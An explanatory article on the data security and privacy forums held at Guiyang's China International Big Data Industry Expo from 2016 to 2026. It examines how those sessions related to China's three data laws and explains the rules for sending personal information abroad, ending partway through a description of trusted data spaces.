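# Data security and cybersecurity forums at the China International Big Data Industry Expo

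## The Expo and China's three data laws

The China International Big Data Industry Expo (数博会) is a trade fair that began in 2015 in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in southwest China. Companies show data products, officials announce policies and standards, and forum speakers discuss how to store, trade and protect data. Alongside the Expo, the city has also run a cyber range, a controlled set of systems on which people practise attack and defense. China's legislature has passed three laws that deal with many of the same subjects, the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law in 2021. Because the Expo predates all three, its security sessions may have anticipated the laws, followed them or developed independently.

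The National Data Administration, the central agency for developing and using data, hosted the 2026 Expo, and the Guizhou provincial government organized it, according to Xinhua's *2026中国国际大数据产业博览会开幕 372家中外企业参展* (向 and 高, 2026). The Expo is older than the agency, which was established on 25 October 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission, the central economic planning body, according to *National Data Administration* on Wikiwand, a mirror of Wikipedia. Editions before that date therefore had other hosts.

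The agency set out the 2026 programme at a press conference in July, as reported in Yicai's *以“词元——数据要素价值释放新路径”为主题，2026中国国际大数据产业博览会将于下月在贵阳举行* (2026). The opening ceremony is followed by an exhibition, forums, competitions, and trade meetings between suppliers and possible buyers. The exhibition was planned to cover 60,000 square metres in 2026. The organizers now call the forums "industry exchange activities", and the 2026 competitions ranged from a contest for AI agents to a drone football league.

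The 2026 edition ran from 28 to 30 August. People's Daily Online gave its theme in English as "Token: A New Path to Value of Data Elements" in *2026 China International Big Data Industry Expo opens in Guiyang* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI language models read and write, and "data elements" is Chinese policy language for data as an economic input, like land or labour. 向 and 高 counted 372 companies and more than 16,000 registered guests, with 26 exchange activities, 7 competitions and 31 trade events scheduled. They published on the first day, so the event counts show what the organizers planned.

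Security was one of the exhibition's five themed areas in that programme, alongside computing power, data supply, AI models and "intelligent experience", but it was not in the title of any of the five main lines the agency announced for the forums. Those were the data industry, high-quality datasets and data labelling, data infrastructure and standards, international cooperation, and practical uses of data. Speakers could still raise security under any of them.

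Outside assessments of the fair are rare. For the 2021 edition, GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency, reported 225 exhibitors on site, 324 online and about 90,000 visitors. The organizers valued the signed contracts at 8.8 billion US dollars. All these figures were well below those of 2019, and few foreigners came, partly because of pandemic travel rules and partly because of the technology conflict between China and the United States. The 2021 figure counts visitors and the 2026 figure counts registered guests, so the two don't show a trend. GTAI also called 2019 the last fair before 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the official account of an unbroken yearly series. A journalist at the July 2026 press conference spoke of eleven consecutive editions, which would have to include one in 2020.

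### Why Guizhou

Guizhou has a commercial reason to talk about security because its business is storing other people's data. It is one of China's economically weaker provinces, and its government turned to data early to improve its position. Its vice-governor, Luo Qiang, told the July press conference that the province began its big data strategy in 2014 by building data centres before most rivals did. The State Council, China's cabinet, named Guizhou as a place for comprehensive big data trials in August 2015, in the plan DigiChina translated as *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data* (2015), and the province became the country's first integrated pilot zone in February 2016. Financial incentives and favourable conditions for power and cooling also did much to attract data centres. By 2021, GTAI found 23 in the Gui'an New Area. Huawei was building one for about 800,000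 servers, and Apple had built its first Chinese data centre in Guiyang for about a billion dollars, with the state-owned majority partner that Chinese law required. A wider data industry developed more slowly. Skilled people were hard to attract, local cloud companies depended mostly on state contracts, and in a ranking that the provincial government itself supported, Guizhou came last among the top ten provinces for the use of big data in business. Construction has continued, and 向 and 高 gave the total at the end of July 2026 as 50 major data centres, finished or under construction, with almost all their computing capacity meant for AI.

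### Three kinds of protection

Cybersecurity, data security and personal information protection overlap, but each covers something different. Cybersecurity is about networks. Article 76 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), defines it as the ability to keep networks running reliably despite attacks, intrusions, misuse and accidents, and to keep the data on them intact, confidential and available.

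Under Article 3 of the Data Security Law, data are secure when they are effectively protected and lawfully used, and their holder is able to keep them so (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021, a scholarly translation from Stanford University). "Data" covers any record of information, electronic or not, including paper files. Because the data must be lawfully used, a company with flawless servers still does not meet this definition if it sells data that it has no right to sell.

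Article 4 of the third law, the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2021), defines personal information as any information related to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymized information.

If an attacker enters a hospital's booking system through an unpatched server and copies the patient files, the break-in is a cybersecurity incident, and the hospital must start its emergency plan, repair the damage and report to the authorities. The copying also makes it a data security incident. If the authorities list those files as important data, meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public interest, the hospital should already have been assessing and reporting the risks. Because the files identify patients, the hospital must also tell the regulator and the patients what leaked, why, what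 harm may follow and what the patients can do about it. It may skip notifying the patients only if its countermeasures effectively prevent harm, and the regulator can still order it to notify them.

The laws can overlap even without a cyberattack. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) described a Beijing company's app that ran in the background and uploaded a list of the other apps its users installed and removed. It also requested storage access it did not need. The cyberspace authorities found violations of both the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, ordered the company to correct them, and issued a warning and a fine.

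### What the laws require

The table lists each law's dates and scope. The National People's Congress' official English text of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) confirms both dates for that law.

| | Cybersecurity Law | Data Security Law | Personal Information Protection Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 7 November 2016; amendment 28 October 2025 | 10 June 2021 | 20 August 2021 |
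| Entry into force | 1 June 2017; amendment 1 January 2026 | 1 September 2021 | 1 November 2021 |
| Who must comply | Owners and managers of networks, and providers of network services | Anyone who handles data in mainland China | Organizations and individuals that decide why and how to handle personal information |
| Coordinating authority | Cyberspace Administration | A central national security body for policy; the Cyberspace Administration for network data | Cyberspace Administration |
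| Top fine for neglecting protection duties | 10 million yuan | 2 million yuan; 10 million for violations that involve core national data | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue |

The Cyberspace Administration is the lead regulator for cybersecurity, personal information and data exports. It shares supervision with other authorities under each of the three laws. The police, the state security authorities and the ministries in charge of particular sectors supervise within their own fields.

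The basic duties under the Cybersecurity Law follow a five-level "ranked protection system", which requires stronger defenses for networks where a successful attack could do more harm. Every network operator must name a person responsible for security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power, transport and finance systems, must also check the backgrounds of key staff, test their security at least once a year and hold regular emergency drills. The drill requirement is relevant to the attack-defense exercises around the Guiyang range. These operators must also keep personal information and important data inside the country unless an export passes a security assessment.

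The legislature did not amend this law for almost nine years. The amendment of October 2025 has 14 articles, and the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) highlights three changes. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to encouraging the use of AI in cyber defense. The maximum fine for neglecting duties under the law rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan for critical infrastructure operators and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other operators, though the new maximums apply only in cases with the gravest consequences. Abroad, the law used to cover only attacks on critical infrastructure with grave results, but now any foreign conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity can bring legal liability. Sanctions such as asset freezes still require severe consequences.

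Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* describes a less conspicuous change, a new clause in Article 42 that requires network operators handling personal information to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law as well. The hospital in the example could hardly have treated the two laws as separate before, but the new clause makes the link explicit.

The Data Security Law is the closest of the three to the business of the Expo because it aims both to develop the data industry and to protect data. One chapter commits the state to a big data strategy, standards, training and a market in which companies can trade data. The protective chapters classify data by importance. All handlers need a management system, staff training and technical safeguards, and they must act at once when they find a leak. Those who hold important data must also name a responsible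 officer and body, assess their risks periodically and send the results to the authorities. Even stricter rules apply to "core national data", which touch national security or the lifelines of the economy.

Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a handler needs a legal ground to process personal information. Consent is the best known, and others include a contract with the person, a statutory duty or a public health emergency. The handler must explain its purposes in plain language, collect no more than it needs, audit itself regularly, and assess the impact before processing sensitive information such as health or biometric data. People can see, correct and in many cases delete the information a handler holds on them. State bodies must also obey the law, but instead of being fined, they are ordered by a superior body to correct violations, and those responsible are disciplined. The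 rules for state bodies are relevant in Guiyang, where a health data platform linked 130 public hospitals and municipal health institutions, as GTAI reported a month before the law passed. GTAI said patient data there were protected against use by third parties, but people in general saw little problem in sharing them with the state.

### The 2025 Regulations and the two agencies

The Network Data Security Management Regulations set more detailed rules for applying all three laws to data on networks. According to the State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the cabinet approved the text on 30 August 2024, promulgated it on 24 September and brought it into force on 1 January 2025. In many places the Regulations add specific figures to general duties. The full text, reproduced on the Mengcheng county government's website as *网络数据安全管理条例*, changes the "periodic" risk assessment of important data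 to a yearly one. A company that finds a flaw in its product that endangers national security or the public interest must report it within 24 hours. Anyone who handles the personal information of ten million people or more takes on some of the duties attached to important data, including appointing a security officer from top management.

The regulations also finally define important data as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision or scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework for Broad Domestic and Extraterritorial* calls this an improvement on the earlier laws but still vague. That seems right, since most companies will not be able to tell from the definition alone whether their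 data qualify. They must identify and declare any data that may qualify, and the authorities for the region or sector must then notify them, or publish the decision, if the data do count as important.

Article 47 of the same Regulations makes the Cyberspace Administration responsible for coordinating network data security and its supervision. The agency also has political weight. The Jamestown Foundation calls it the "front office" of the Communist Party's commission for cybersecurity. The national data authority, now the National Data Administration, is responsible only for security matters that arise in its own work of managing data.

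Most of that work is promotion. At the July 2026 press conference, the agency's deputy head, Yu Ying, spoke of registering property rights in data, connecting more than 40,000 organizations to shared data infrastructure and building datasets for AI. The agency also planned to release more than 20 sets of rules, industry standards and case studies at the Expo. Some of these may well shape how companies protect data. But the penalty articles in the Regulations name the cyberspace, telecommunications and police authorities, and in one case state security. They do not name the data authority, so a company that follows advice given at the Expo still answers to those bodies if its data leak.

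## Data security forums and the timing of the laws

Data security has had its own forum at the Expo since at least 2016, the year the legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law. Local journalists reported who spoke at some of these sessions and what they argued. For others, the only evidence is an advance announcement of the organizers' plans.

The sessions could have "tracked" the laws in three ways. Speakers may have anticipated a law by calling for rules that did not exist yet, explained a law after it passed, or influenced what the legislature wrote. Influence is the hardest to show, because a speech given before a law may have had no effect on it.

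### Calls for rules, 2016 to 2021

The second China Big Data Security High-level Forum ran on 25 and 26 May 2016 as part of that year's Expo. Yang (2016), in *Big data security becomes hot topic at Guiyang data expo*, reported that the organizers invited more than 500 guests from government, companies and universities. The theme was innovation for development and data management for security. Guiyang's vice mayor, Liu Chuncheng, opened the forum, and Qing Yu of the Cyberspace Administration spoke about the security of the country's big data. Yang did not report Qing's argument, which would have been useful to know because the Cybersecurity Law was adopted less than six months later and Qing's agency now leads its enforcement.

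Other speakers at the 2016 Expo did ask for better protection. The internet scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger called trust the key to data security and said developed laws were essential, as Yang (2016) reported in *Renowned Internet analyst and big data guru shares insights at Guiyang expo*. Qi Xiangdong was then president of Qihoo 360, a security software company with a commercial interest in warning about data risks. He called big data "a double-edged sword" that brings both business and risk, according to Xinhua's *Experts call for better protection of data security* (2016).

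The third forum in the series was due on 25 May 2017, a week before the Cybersecurity Law took effect. China Daily (2017) announced a full day on data security and national cybersecurity strategy, with more than 300 invited guests. It did not announce a briefing on the new law, although the date would have suited one.

In 2020, the pandemic forced the organizers to replace the usual fair with what they called a global communication campaign. Guiyang Daily, the city's newspaper, reported in August 2025 that the campaign ran from 26 May to 30 September and consisted of 78 online and in-person events. This probably explains why the official series has no gap in 2020, while GTAI called 2019 the last fair before 2021.

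The Expo returned on 26 May 2021, two weeks before the legislature adopted the Data Security Law. Global Times (2021) reported that analysts wanted more spending on security, and rules to make both Chinese and foreign companies protect consumer data better. *Cybersecurity paramount in big data age* (Ouyang and Yang, 2021) reported that officials and experts at the Expo also called for stronger regulation of cyberspace, and for government and business to work together against the risks of big data and networked factory equipment.

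### Guizhou's own regulations

Guizhou and its capital began regulating data before the national Data Security Law. Wu Dahua, a professor at Southeast University and former party secretary of Guizhou's academy of social sciences, described the province's record on 29 August 2025 at an Expo session on digital law, hosted by a Zhejiang University laboratory and a Shanghai legal technology company. According to *推动法治、法学与“数”同步前行* (章, 2025), Wu said that Guizhou issued China's first local big data regulation in 2016. It later added a regulation on big data security (贵州省大数据安全保障条例) and another to promote the circulation and trading of data. Wu also said that Guizhou had more such regulations than any other province, though he has long ties to it.

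In 章's report of the talk, Wu did not give a date for the security regulation. It is from about 2019, and Guiyang's municipal regulation on the same subject is from about 2018, though these two dates are less certain than the others in this section. If they are right, both local regulations came before the Data Security Law of 2021 and its first public draft, which DigiChina dated to 2020. The Cybersecurity Law was already in force, so local lawmakers could build on national rules for networks, but not yet on a national law about data as such.

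### Sessions after the laws

Both the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law were in force by the next Expo, which was held entirely online on 26 May 2022. Its Data Security Forum is known only from an announcement, *Data Security Forum to kick off at 2022 Big Data Expo* (2022), which lists planned talks on the growth of the security industry, advances in protective technology and the training of specialists, but none on the new laws.

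Two other sessions announced for the same day were more about using data. China Daily (2022) previewed a forum on data trading, with talks on governance, the value of data and their orderly flow between industries. The other forum, on "personal data centers", had a legal motive. *China's first personal data center forum to be held* (2022) reported that new laws and policies were changing how organizations had to process data, and that speakers would discuss the protection and development of personal data together.

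The political emphasis changed again before the following Expo. On 19 December 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published an opinion on building basic institutions for data. People usually call it the "Data Twenty Articles" (数据二十条) after its 20 measures, which cover property rights in data, circulation and trading, income distribution, and security governance. The document is policy, not law. It sets out what ministries and local governments should build, while the duties and fines remain in the three laws.

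Its approach to property plays down ownership and stresses the right to use data, as Zheng Junfang, Alibaba's chief risk officer, summarized it at the 2023 Expo. A bus company, for example, could license its passenger counts to a shop chain without first settling whether the company, the city or the passengers own them. Zheng wanted protection for the rights of everyone who trades, processes or passes on data.

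Zheng spoke at one of two forums on 25 May 2023 that dealt directly with security or supervision. Zheng's forum covered the security industry after the Data Twenty Articles, under the motto that security comes first for data elements. The Expo's executive committee hosted it. The organizers were the Cyber Security Association of China, two engineering research centres for big data security, and a committee of the national federation of industry and commerce, as 王 (2023) and colleagues at Guiyang Daily reported.

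Most speakers came from companies or industry bodies. Zhang Bei, president of 360 Group, said that professional criminal organizations had replaced small-time hackers as the main international threat, and that AI might be a double-edged sword, the image Qi had used for big data seven years earlier. Miao Shouye, who ran network and information security at the telecoms operator China Unicom, saw severe dangers but also thought the security industry was ready to grow. Huang Peng of China Telecom recommended first improving the management of data assets and legal compliance, then building basic security capabilities, and then combining the technical systems. Ammar Jaffri of Pakistan compared data security to the climate, which no country can manage alone. Li Yuhang of the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch said that the group had asked the United Nations to include "digital trust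 and security" in its Global Digital Compact.

On the practical side, Li Yuxiao, the cybersecurity association's secretary-general, explained a national occupational standard for data security engineers, and a panel discussed the risks of ChatGPT and similar systems. One of the organizers, the Guizhou research centre for big data security, signed cooperation agreements with a transport research institute and the environment ministry's information centre, so the forum was partly a place for security bodies to find partners and customers.

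The organizers had announced a third event for 2023, a "high-level dialogue" on data security. According to *Big Data Expo 2023 to hold high-level dialogue on data security* (2023), it was to cover compliance with data security policies and regulations, with guests from government departments, telecoms operators, security companies and platforms. It may have been held as the security industry forum, since its planned subjects and guests overlap with the forum's.

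### Shen Changxiang and supervision throughout

The other forum on 25 May 2023 covered data supervision. Its motto was about opening up data lawfully while protecting rights and interests. Speakers included an official who oversees online trading at the national market regulator, a standards expert, a representative of Beijing's data exchange, and Zheng Lei, a Fudan University professor who studies open government data.

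Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made the fullest argument for control. The Communist Party's 2022 congress had called for faster progress towards making China strong in cyberspace. Without cybersecurity there is no national security, Shen said, so development depends on security. People had worked hard to refine big data into a "diamond mine", and the more valuable it became, the more its safety mattered. Shen therefore wanted supervision of the whole process, in five steps:

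1. Assign a protection level.
2. Review and register it, then build to the required standard.
3. Test strictly once construction is complete.
4. Inspect regularly and remove hidden dangers.
5. Deal with cybercriminals.

The steps closely resemble the ranked protection system under the Cybersecurity Law. Shen extended that system to data, and so did Qu Jie of the police ministry's evaluation centre for ranked protection, who told an Expo forum on media the same day how to use it as a common basis for securing critical infrastructure and data.

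The method has the advantage of checking a system both before and after it goes into use, but it applies to systems rather than datasets. If a hospital with a well-protected network lawfully passes a copy of some records to a research company, Shen's steps would apply again to the company's own network. But as 王 reported them, the steps do not settle what the company may do with the records or who is responsible if it passes them on. These are the questions a data market raises most often, and the Data Twenty Articles had just made such a market a priority.

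The forum's output was also more about using data than supervising them. Participants released a health platform, a service card for young people, a digital model of public transport and a report on open transport data. The health platform came from a national engineering research centre for big data in government. Shen, the forum's main advocate of supervision, seems to have had a link to this platform. According to a brochure by the CETC Big Data Research Institute, Shen chaired the expert committee of a national laboratory with the same name and field as the centre.

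### From protection to safe circulation

There is little evidence about security at the 2024 Expo. The Guiyang Municipal Internet Information Office's Expo page carried the headline "Alliance formed to safeguard terminal device security". Terminal devices are equipment, such as phones and computers, that people use to connect to a network. The headline does not identify the alliance's members or what they agreed to do.

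A session on "data security governance and development" (数据安全治理与发展) was on the programme for 27 to 29 August 2025. It too is known only from an announcement, which Guiyang Daily printed when tickets went on sale. The title fits that year's official policy. The National Data Administration had asked companies for model cases of security in data circulation, under its *关于征集数据流通安全治理典型案例的通知*. Cases could cover, for example, a company's rules for sharing data, the division of responsibility when something goes wrong, or ways to prevent misuse. They had to be complete and to have produced economic or social benefits, so a company that protected its data by sharing none of it would probably not have qualified.

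The security company Qi'anxin planned to exhibit tools that prevent leaks, audit databases and let organizations compute on data without seeing it, according to *Data and security innovations to shine at Big Data Expo 2025* (2025). The preview promised "compliant data circulation" in health care and finance and said more than 3,000 government and medical institutions used the products. It included no outside evidence of how well they worked.

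The 2026 session, titled 数智共振·安全筑基 (roughly "data and intelligence in resonance, security as the foundation"), was about data for AI. The organizing committee of the West Lake cybersecurity conference ran it with help from Anheng Information (安恒信息), a security company. The main account of its content is *专访｜安恒信息CTO刘博* (卢, 2026), a Xinhua interview with the company's chief technology officer, Liu Bo. Liu said the session was about how to run and secure "data factories", which collect, clean and label data for training AI.

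Liu's case for "dynamic" security was the clearest statement of the change in themes. Liu argued that data are useful when they move, but traditional "static" security locks them away to keep intruders out. Dynamic security would let data flow and protect them wherever they go. Software would label data by sensitivity and monitor each use. Organizations could then share harmless data unchanged, mask or watermark moderately sensitive data, and let others compute on the most sensitive data without seeing them.

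This addresses the gap in Shen's five steps, since the controls are meant to work after data leave their original system. But every new recipient and connection is also another possible point of failure. Liu gave examples of where the company had installed such systems, but no figures on leaks prevented or attacks resisted. Anheng sells these products, and Liu said in the same interview that companies could soon measure and trade security itself.

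Shen, too, had adapted the argument by then. In 2023 it had concerned dangers to data, and he now extended it to what people build with data. At another 2026 session, on 29 August, he said that AI trained on untrustworthy data may produce errors and hallucinations, as 许 and 李 (2026) reported in *直击数博会｜AI+可信数据空间加速融合 “政产学研用”如何协同攻坚？*.

Half of the 2016 theme was already about development, so only the emphasis changed. Security increasingly appeared on the programme as a condition for trade and AI, and less as an aim in itself. National policy moved the same way. Yicai reported that when the National Data Administration met security companies in July 2026, the agenda was to hold the "bottom line" of security while speeding up the use of data.

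Qi Xiangdong, now chairman of Qi'anxin, complained at a Beijing conference in 2026 that Chinese organizations generally treat legal compliance as enough and cope badly with real attacks. He said they spend under 2% of their IT budgets on security, compared with more than 15% at US civilian federal agencies, according to 环球网's *BCS 2026* (2026). Qi would profit from higher spending, but his complaint is a fair reason not to treat forums on compliance as evidence of good defenses.

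### Did the sessions track the laws?

The table puts the sessions and the legal milestones in order. "Announced" means that the only evidence is from before the event.

| Date | Session at the Expo | Law or policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May 2016 | Second Big Data Security High-level Forum (reported) | |
| 7 November 2016 | | Cybersecurity Law adopted |
| 25 May 2017 | Third Big Data Security High-level Forum (announced) | |
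| 1 June 2017 | | Cybersecurity Law in force |
| About 2018 | | Guiyang's big data security regulation |
| About 2019 | | Guizhou's big data security regulation |
| 2020 | | First public draft of the Data Security Law |
| 29 April 2021 | | Second draft of the Data Security Law published |
| Late May 2021 | Calls for stronger regulation and data protection (reported) | |
| 10 June 2021 | | Data Security Law adopted |
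| 20 August 2021 | | Personal Information Protection Law adopted |
| 1 September 2021 | | Data Security Law in force |
| 1 November 2021 | | Personal Information Protection Law in force |
| 26 May 2022 | Online Data Security Forum (announced) | |
| 19 December 2022 | | Data Twenty Articles published |
| 25 May 2023 | Forums on data supervision and on the security industry (both reported) | |
| 2024 | Terminal security alliance (headline only) | |
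| 1 January 2025 | | Network Data Security Management Regulations in force |
| 27–29 August 2025 | Data security governance and development (announced) | |
| 1 January 2026 | | Amended Cybersecurity Law in force |
| 28–30 August 2026 | Security as a foundation for AI data (described by its co-organizer) | |

A forum's closeness in time to a law proves little about whether the two are connected, because the Expo takes place every year and any law will fall within a few months of a session.

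Speakers in 2016 and 2021 called for laws or stronger rules shortly before the legislature adopted them, which is some evidence that the forums anticipated legislation. But the speakers were hardly ahead of the lawmakers. The law adopted in November 2016 was presumably well into drafting by May, and the second draft of the Data Security Law was already public by the 2021 Expo. The speakers' demands were also general, and the reports contain no detailed proposal that later became a provision. The local regulations are a better example of anticipation, but they were the work of legislators, not the forums.

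The evidence best supports the view that the forums explained new rules, although the speakers mostly explained policy rather than law. The 2023 security industry forum was about the Data Twenty Articles, published five months earlier, and Huang and Zheng both interpreted them for companies. Qu's talk applied the ranked protection system, which is based on the Cybersecurity Law, and the announcements for 2022 and 2023 mentioned new legal requirements and compliance. But none of the talks that Guiyang Daily summarized from the two main forums of 2023 explained the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law, and Liu did not mention the amended Cybersecurity Law in the 2026 interview.

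There is no direct evidence that the forums influenced the national laws, such as a drafter crediting a session or a specific proposal appearing first in Guiyang and then in the legal text. A rough check is possible for the 2021 Expo. In *开启数据安全治理新篇章*, 段, 蔡 and 胡 (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, compared the April draft with the June law and found them largely the same. The main changes included a national coordination mechanism under the top security leadership, the new category of core national data, and higher fines for giving data to foreign courts or law enforcement without permission. These do not match what speakers and analysts at the Expo had asked for, which was consumer protection, investment and partnerships with business. The two weeks between the Expo and the law would also have left very little time to act on their requests.

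The local regulations came first and might have served as a model for the national laws, but the dates alone do not show that national drafters used them. Expo sessions are most likely to influence legal texts at the local level. For the 2025 edition, Guiyang's big data bureau planned a seminar where experts would review the city's draft regulation on promoting the digital economy, according to Guiyang Daily's preview. That would have given participants a direct chance to change a draft, though it was municipal and concerned the digital economy rather than data security.

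## Sessions on personal information and cross-border data

User privacy was a prominent subject at the 2018 Expo, three years before China had a Personal Information Protection Law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May, the day before the Expo opened. Facebook, which had a booth in Guiyang, faced a lawsuit in California over the data its app collected on users and their friends. The organizers made data security the subject of one of eight "high-end dialogues", according to China Daily's *World-famous enterprises to discuss big data in Guiyang* (2018).

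### What speakers said about privacy in 2018

Wu Hequan, chairman of the Internet Society of China, described leaks of personal information as a downside of the country's lead in online shopping and mobile payments. In a speech that 中国电子报 (2018) excerpted, Wu said hackers could piece together a person's data from networks, email, purchases and home addresses. Xinhua Silk Road's *Big data expo focuses on big data security* (2018) gave figures without attributing them to anyone at the Expo. Gemalto, which sold security products, counted about 1.9 billion leaked records worldwide in the first half of 2017, 164% more than in the previous six months. A Chinese research firm found that 96.6% of Android apps obtained access to private data on the phone, and that 25.3% did so improperly. The app figures concern harm by the companies that collect the data, rather than by the hackers Wu described.

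Some of the proposed remedies were technical. Wu wanted to use big data and AI to improve security. He also supported a national data-sharing platform, which would be an attractive target if its defenses failed. The physicist Pan Jianwei promoted quantum communication, which uses the properties of single particles to distribute encryption keys. It can protect a message on its way to a company, but doesn't affect how the company uses it afterwards.

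Other speakers wanted legislation. The computer scientist Mei Hong called for laws on data security and privacy to protect the state, organizations and individuals, with industry rules and company policies beneath them. Qing Yu, the cyberspace official who had also spoken in 2016, said the authorities were speeding up work on laws and had begun to draft big data security standards. Fournier-Viger (2018), a computer science professor who attended, wrote in *China International BigData Industry Expo 2018 (a brief report)* that at the opening ceremony Wang Chen, a vice-chairman of the national legislature's standing committee, stressed the protection of personal data and a vice-minister of industry spoke of strengthening the law.

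In September 2018, the standing committee put a personal information law and a data security law on its five-year legislative plan. The speeches in May were consistent with that plan. Wang was one of the legislature's leaders, so the speeches more likely reflected existing plans than prompted them.

Companies also used the subject to promote themselves. Zheng Yelai, the head of Huawei Cloud, complained that data was expensive to obtain legally and that compliance rules on data sovereignty were unclear. He said his company did not take customers' data illegally or make money from that data. 环球网 reported his remarks without independent verification.

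Few later sessions on personal information are on record. The clearest example is the 2022 forum on personal data centers, known only from its announcement. Yicai's list of the five main themes for the 2026 forums did not include personal information. Coverage of the Expo is too patchy to rule out other sessions, but none seems to have attracted as much attention as the 2018 debate.

### Three routes for sending personal information abroad

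The Personal Information Protection Law offers three main routes for exporting personal information. In a security assessment, the exporter applies through its provincial cyberspace office, and the national Cyberspace Administration decides whether the transfer may go ahead. Under the standard contract route, the exporter and the foreign recipient sign a contract written by the Cyberspace Administration and file it with the provincial office within ten working days after it takes effect. For certification, an approved body examines how the exporter and recipient handle the data. Detailed rules for certification took effect on 1 January 2026.

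The route for sending data abroad depends on the exporter, the kind of data and the number of people whose data is sent. The Cyberspace Administration set the thresholds in its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows of March 2024, which relaxed earlier rules. The count of people restarts each 1 January.

| Exporter and data | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Any exporter, important data | Security assessment |
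| Critical infrastructure operator, any number of people | Security assessment |
| Other exporter, ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Other exporter, sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Other exporter, ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 999,999 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Other exporter, sensitive personal information of 1 to 9,999 people | Standard contract or certification |
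| Other exporter, ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Some transfers of personal information need none of the three routes, whatever their size. These include transfers of data needed for a contract with the person, such as a flight booking, staff data needed to manage employees under lawful company rules or collective contracts, and data needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. Personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back is also exempt if the company adds no personal information or important data from China. Free trade zones can list the data that still need a route, and companies there may export the rest without one. Data exported for academic cooperation are exempt only if they contain no personal information or important data, so the exemption does not cover patient records.

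### A Guiyang hospital with a foreign research partner

Suppose a hospital in Guiyang wants to study diabetes with a university abroad. The hospital is not a critical infrastructure operator, and the authorities have not classified its records as important data. It asks 8,400 patients for permission, and 400 refuse.

Health data count as sensitive, and the remaining 8,000 patients are below the limit of 10,000, so the hospital can use the standard contract or certification. It would need one of the two even for 50 patients, because the exemption for small transfers covers only ordinary personal information. If the hospital instead sent the university the names and email addresses of 50,000 people who had registered for a public lecture, it would need neither.

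The hospital must tell patients the recipient of their data, the purpose of the transfer, and how they can exercise their rights. It also needs their specific consent to the transfer, because the law does not accept a general agreement for sensitive data or exports where consent is the legal ground, 环球网 reported. Before sending any data, the hospital must assess how the transfer could affect patients.

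In September, the university asks for data on another 2,500 patients. This would bring the year's total to 10,500, so the hospital needs a security assessment before it sends the new batch. It could wait until January, when the count restarts, but the standard contract rules forbid exporters from splitting up data to avoid an assessment.

Replacing the names with codes does not reduce the count. If the hospital keeps the list that links codes to patients, the records are only "de-identified", not anonymized. The 21st Century Business Herald's *个人信息保护法企业合规启示报告* explains the difference. Data are anonymized, and therefore outside the law, only if nobody can identify the patients or reverse the process. A table of average blood sugar by age group would normally qualify if the groups are large enough. The rules would still apply if the hospital kept the records in Guiyang and let the foreign researchers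 log in, because the Cyberspace Administration treats such access as an export.

Health rules may add further steps. Under measures the National Health Commission issued in 2018, institutions must keep health data on servers in China and have necessary exports reviewed for security as the law requires. If the records include genetic data, the rules on human genetic resources also apply. The hospital would be wise to consult the health authorities even if far fewer than 10,000 patients are involved.

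### Cross-border data at the Expo

The National Data Administration scheduled a three-hour panel for 28 August 2025 where foreign companies could raise such problems, say what they needed to work in China's data market, and suggest ways to cooperate internationally. Deutsche Telekom's *Big Data Expo 2025* (2025) announced Sven Löffler, who runs the data space business at its subsidiary T-Systems, as a speaker. This shows that a consultation was planned, but not what the companies asked for or whether the agency changed anything afterwards. The agency could not have changed the export thresholds itself, because the Cyberspace Administration sets them.

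There is even less evidence about the 2025 "Digital Silk Road" session, and it is unclear whether its speakers discussed data exports. Xinhua's *探路“词元经济” 释放数据价值* (2026) announced that a 2026 China-Thailand digital economy forum would cover cross-border data flows. Xinhua's *以数为钥 智启全球* (2026) reported that the forum took place and counted 28 exhibitors from 13 foreign countries, but it did not describe the discussion.

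The most detailed foreign contribution is an interview that Hanno Focken (韩诺), managing director of Catena-X, gave to Guiyang Daily at the 2025 Expo. Catena-X is a network that began in Germany and lets carmakers and their suppliers exchange data. Focken said it had worked hard on compliance and standardization to make its systems fit the relevant rules. He hoped for a single global standard for data spaces and said that the association reserved a third of its seats for Chinese carmakers (*携手共绘数字经济高质量发展新蓝图*, 2025).

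With a common standard, a Chinese parts supplier would not have to build a separate system for every foreign customer, but it would still need a security assessment before sending files abroad that included important data about production. Focken did not explain in the interview how Catena-X handles such cases.

### How a trusted data space works

A trusted data space is meant to let organizations use each other's data without handing over control. Many older platforms copied everything into one central database. In a trusted data space, the data generally stay with their holder, and the members agree on rules for using them, as Park Ji-min explained in a column for South Korea's Electronic Times (2026). If the Guiyang hospital and a Chinese research company belonged to one, a typical exchange would go like this:

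1. **Identity.** The operator of the space checks who the company is and gives it a digital credential. Focken put this first as well, because members need to know whether they can trust a newcomer.
2. **Usage terms.** The hospital lists the dataset in a catalogue and decides who may use it, for what purpose, for how long and under what conditions. It might allow one study of diabetes drugs for six months and forbid any attempt to identify patients.
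3. **Connectors.** Each side runs software that checks the other's credential and applies the terms. Both must also use the same definitions, so that "admission date" means the same thing in both systems.
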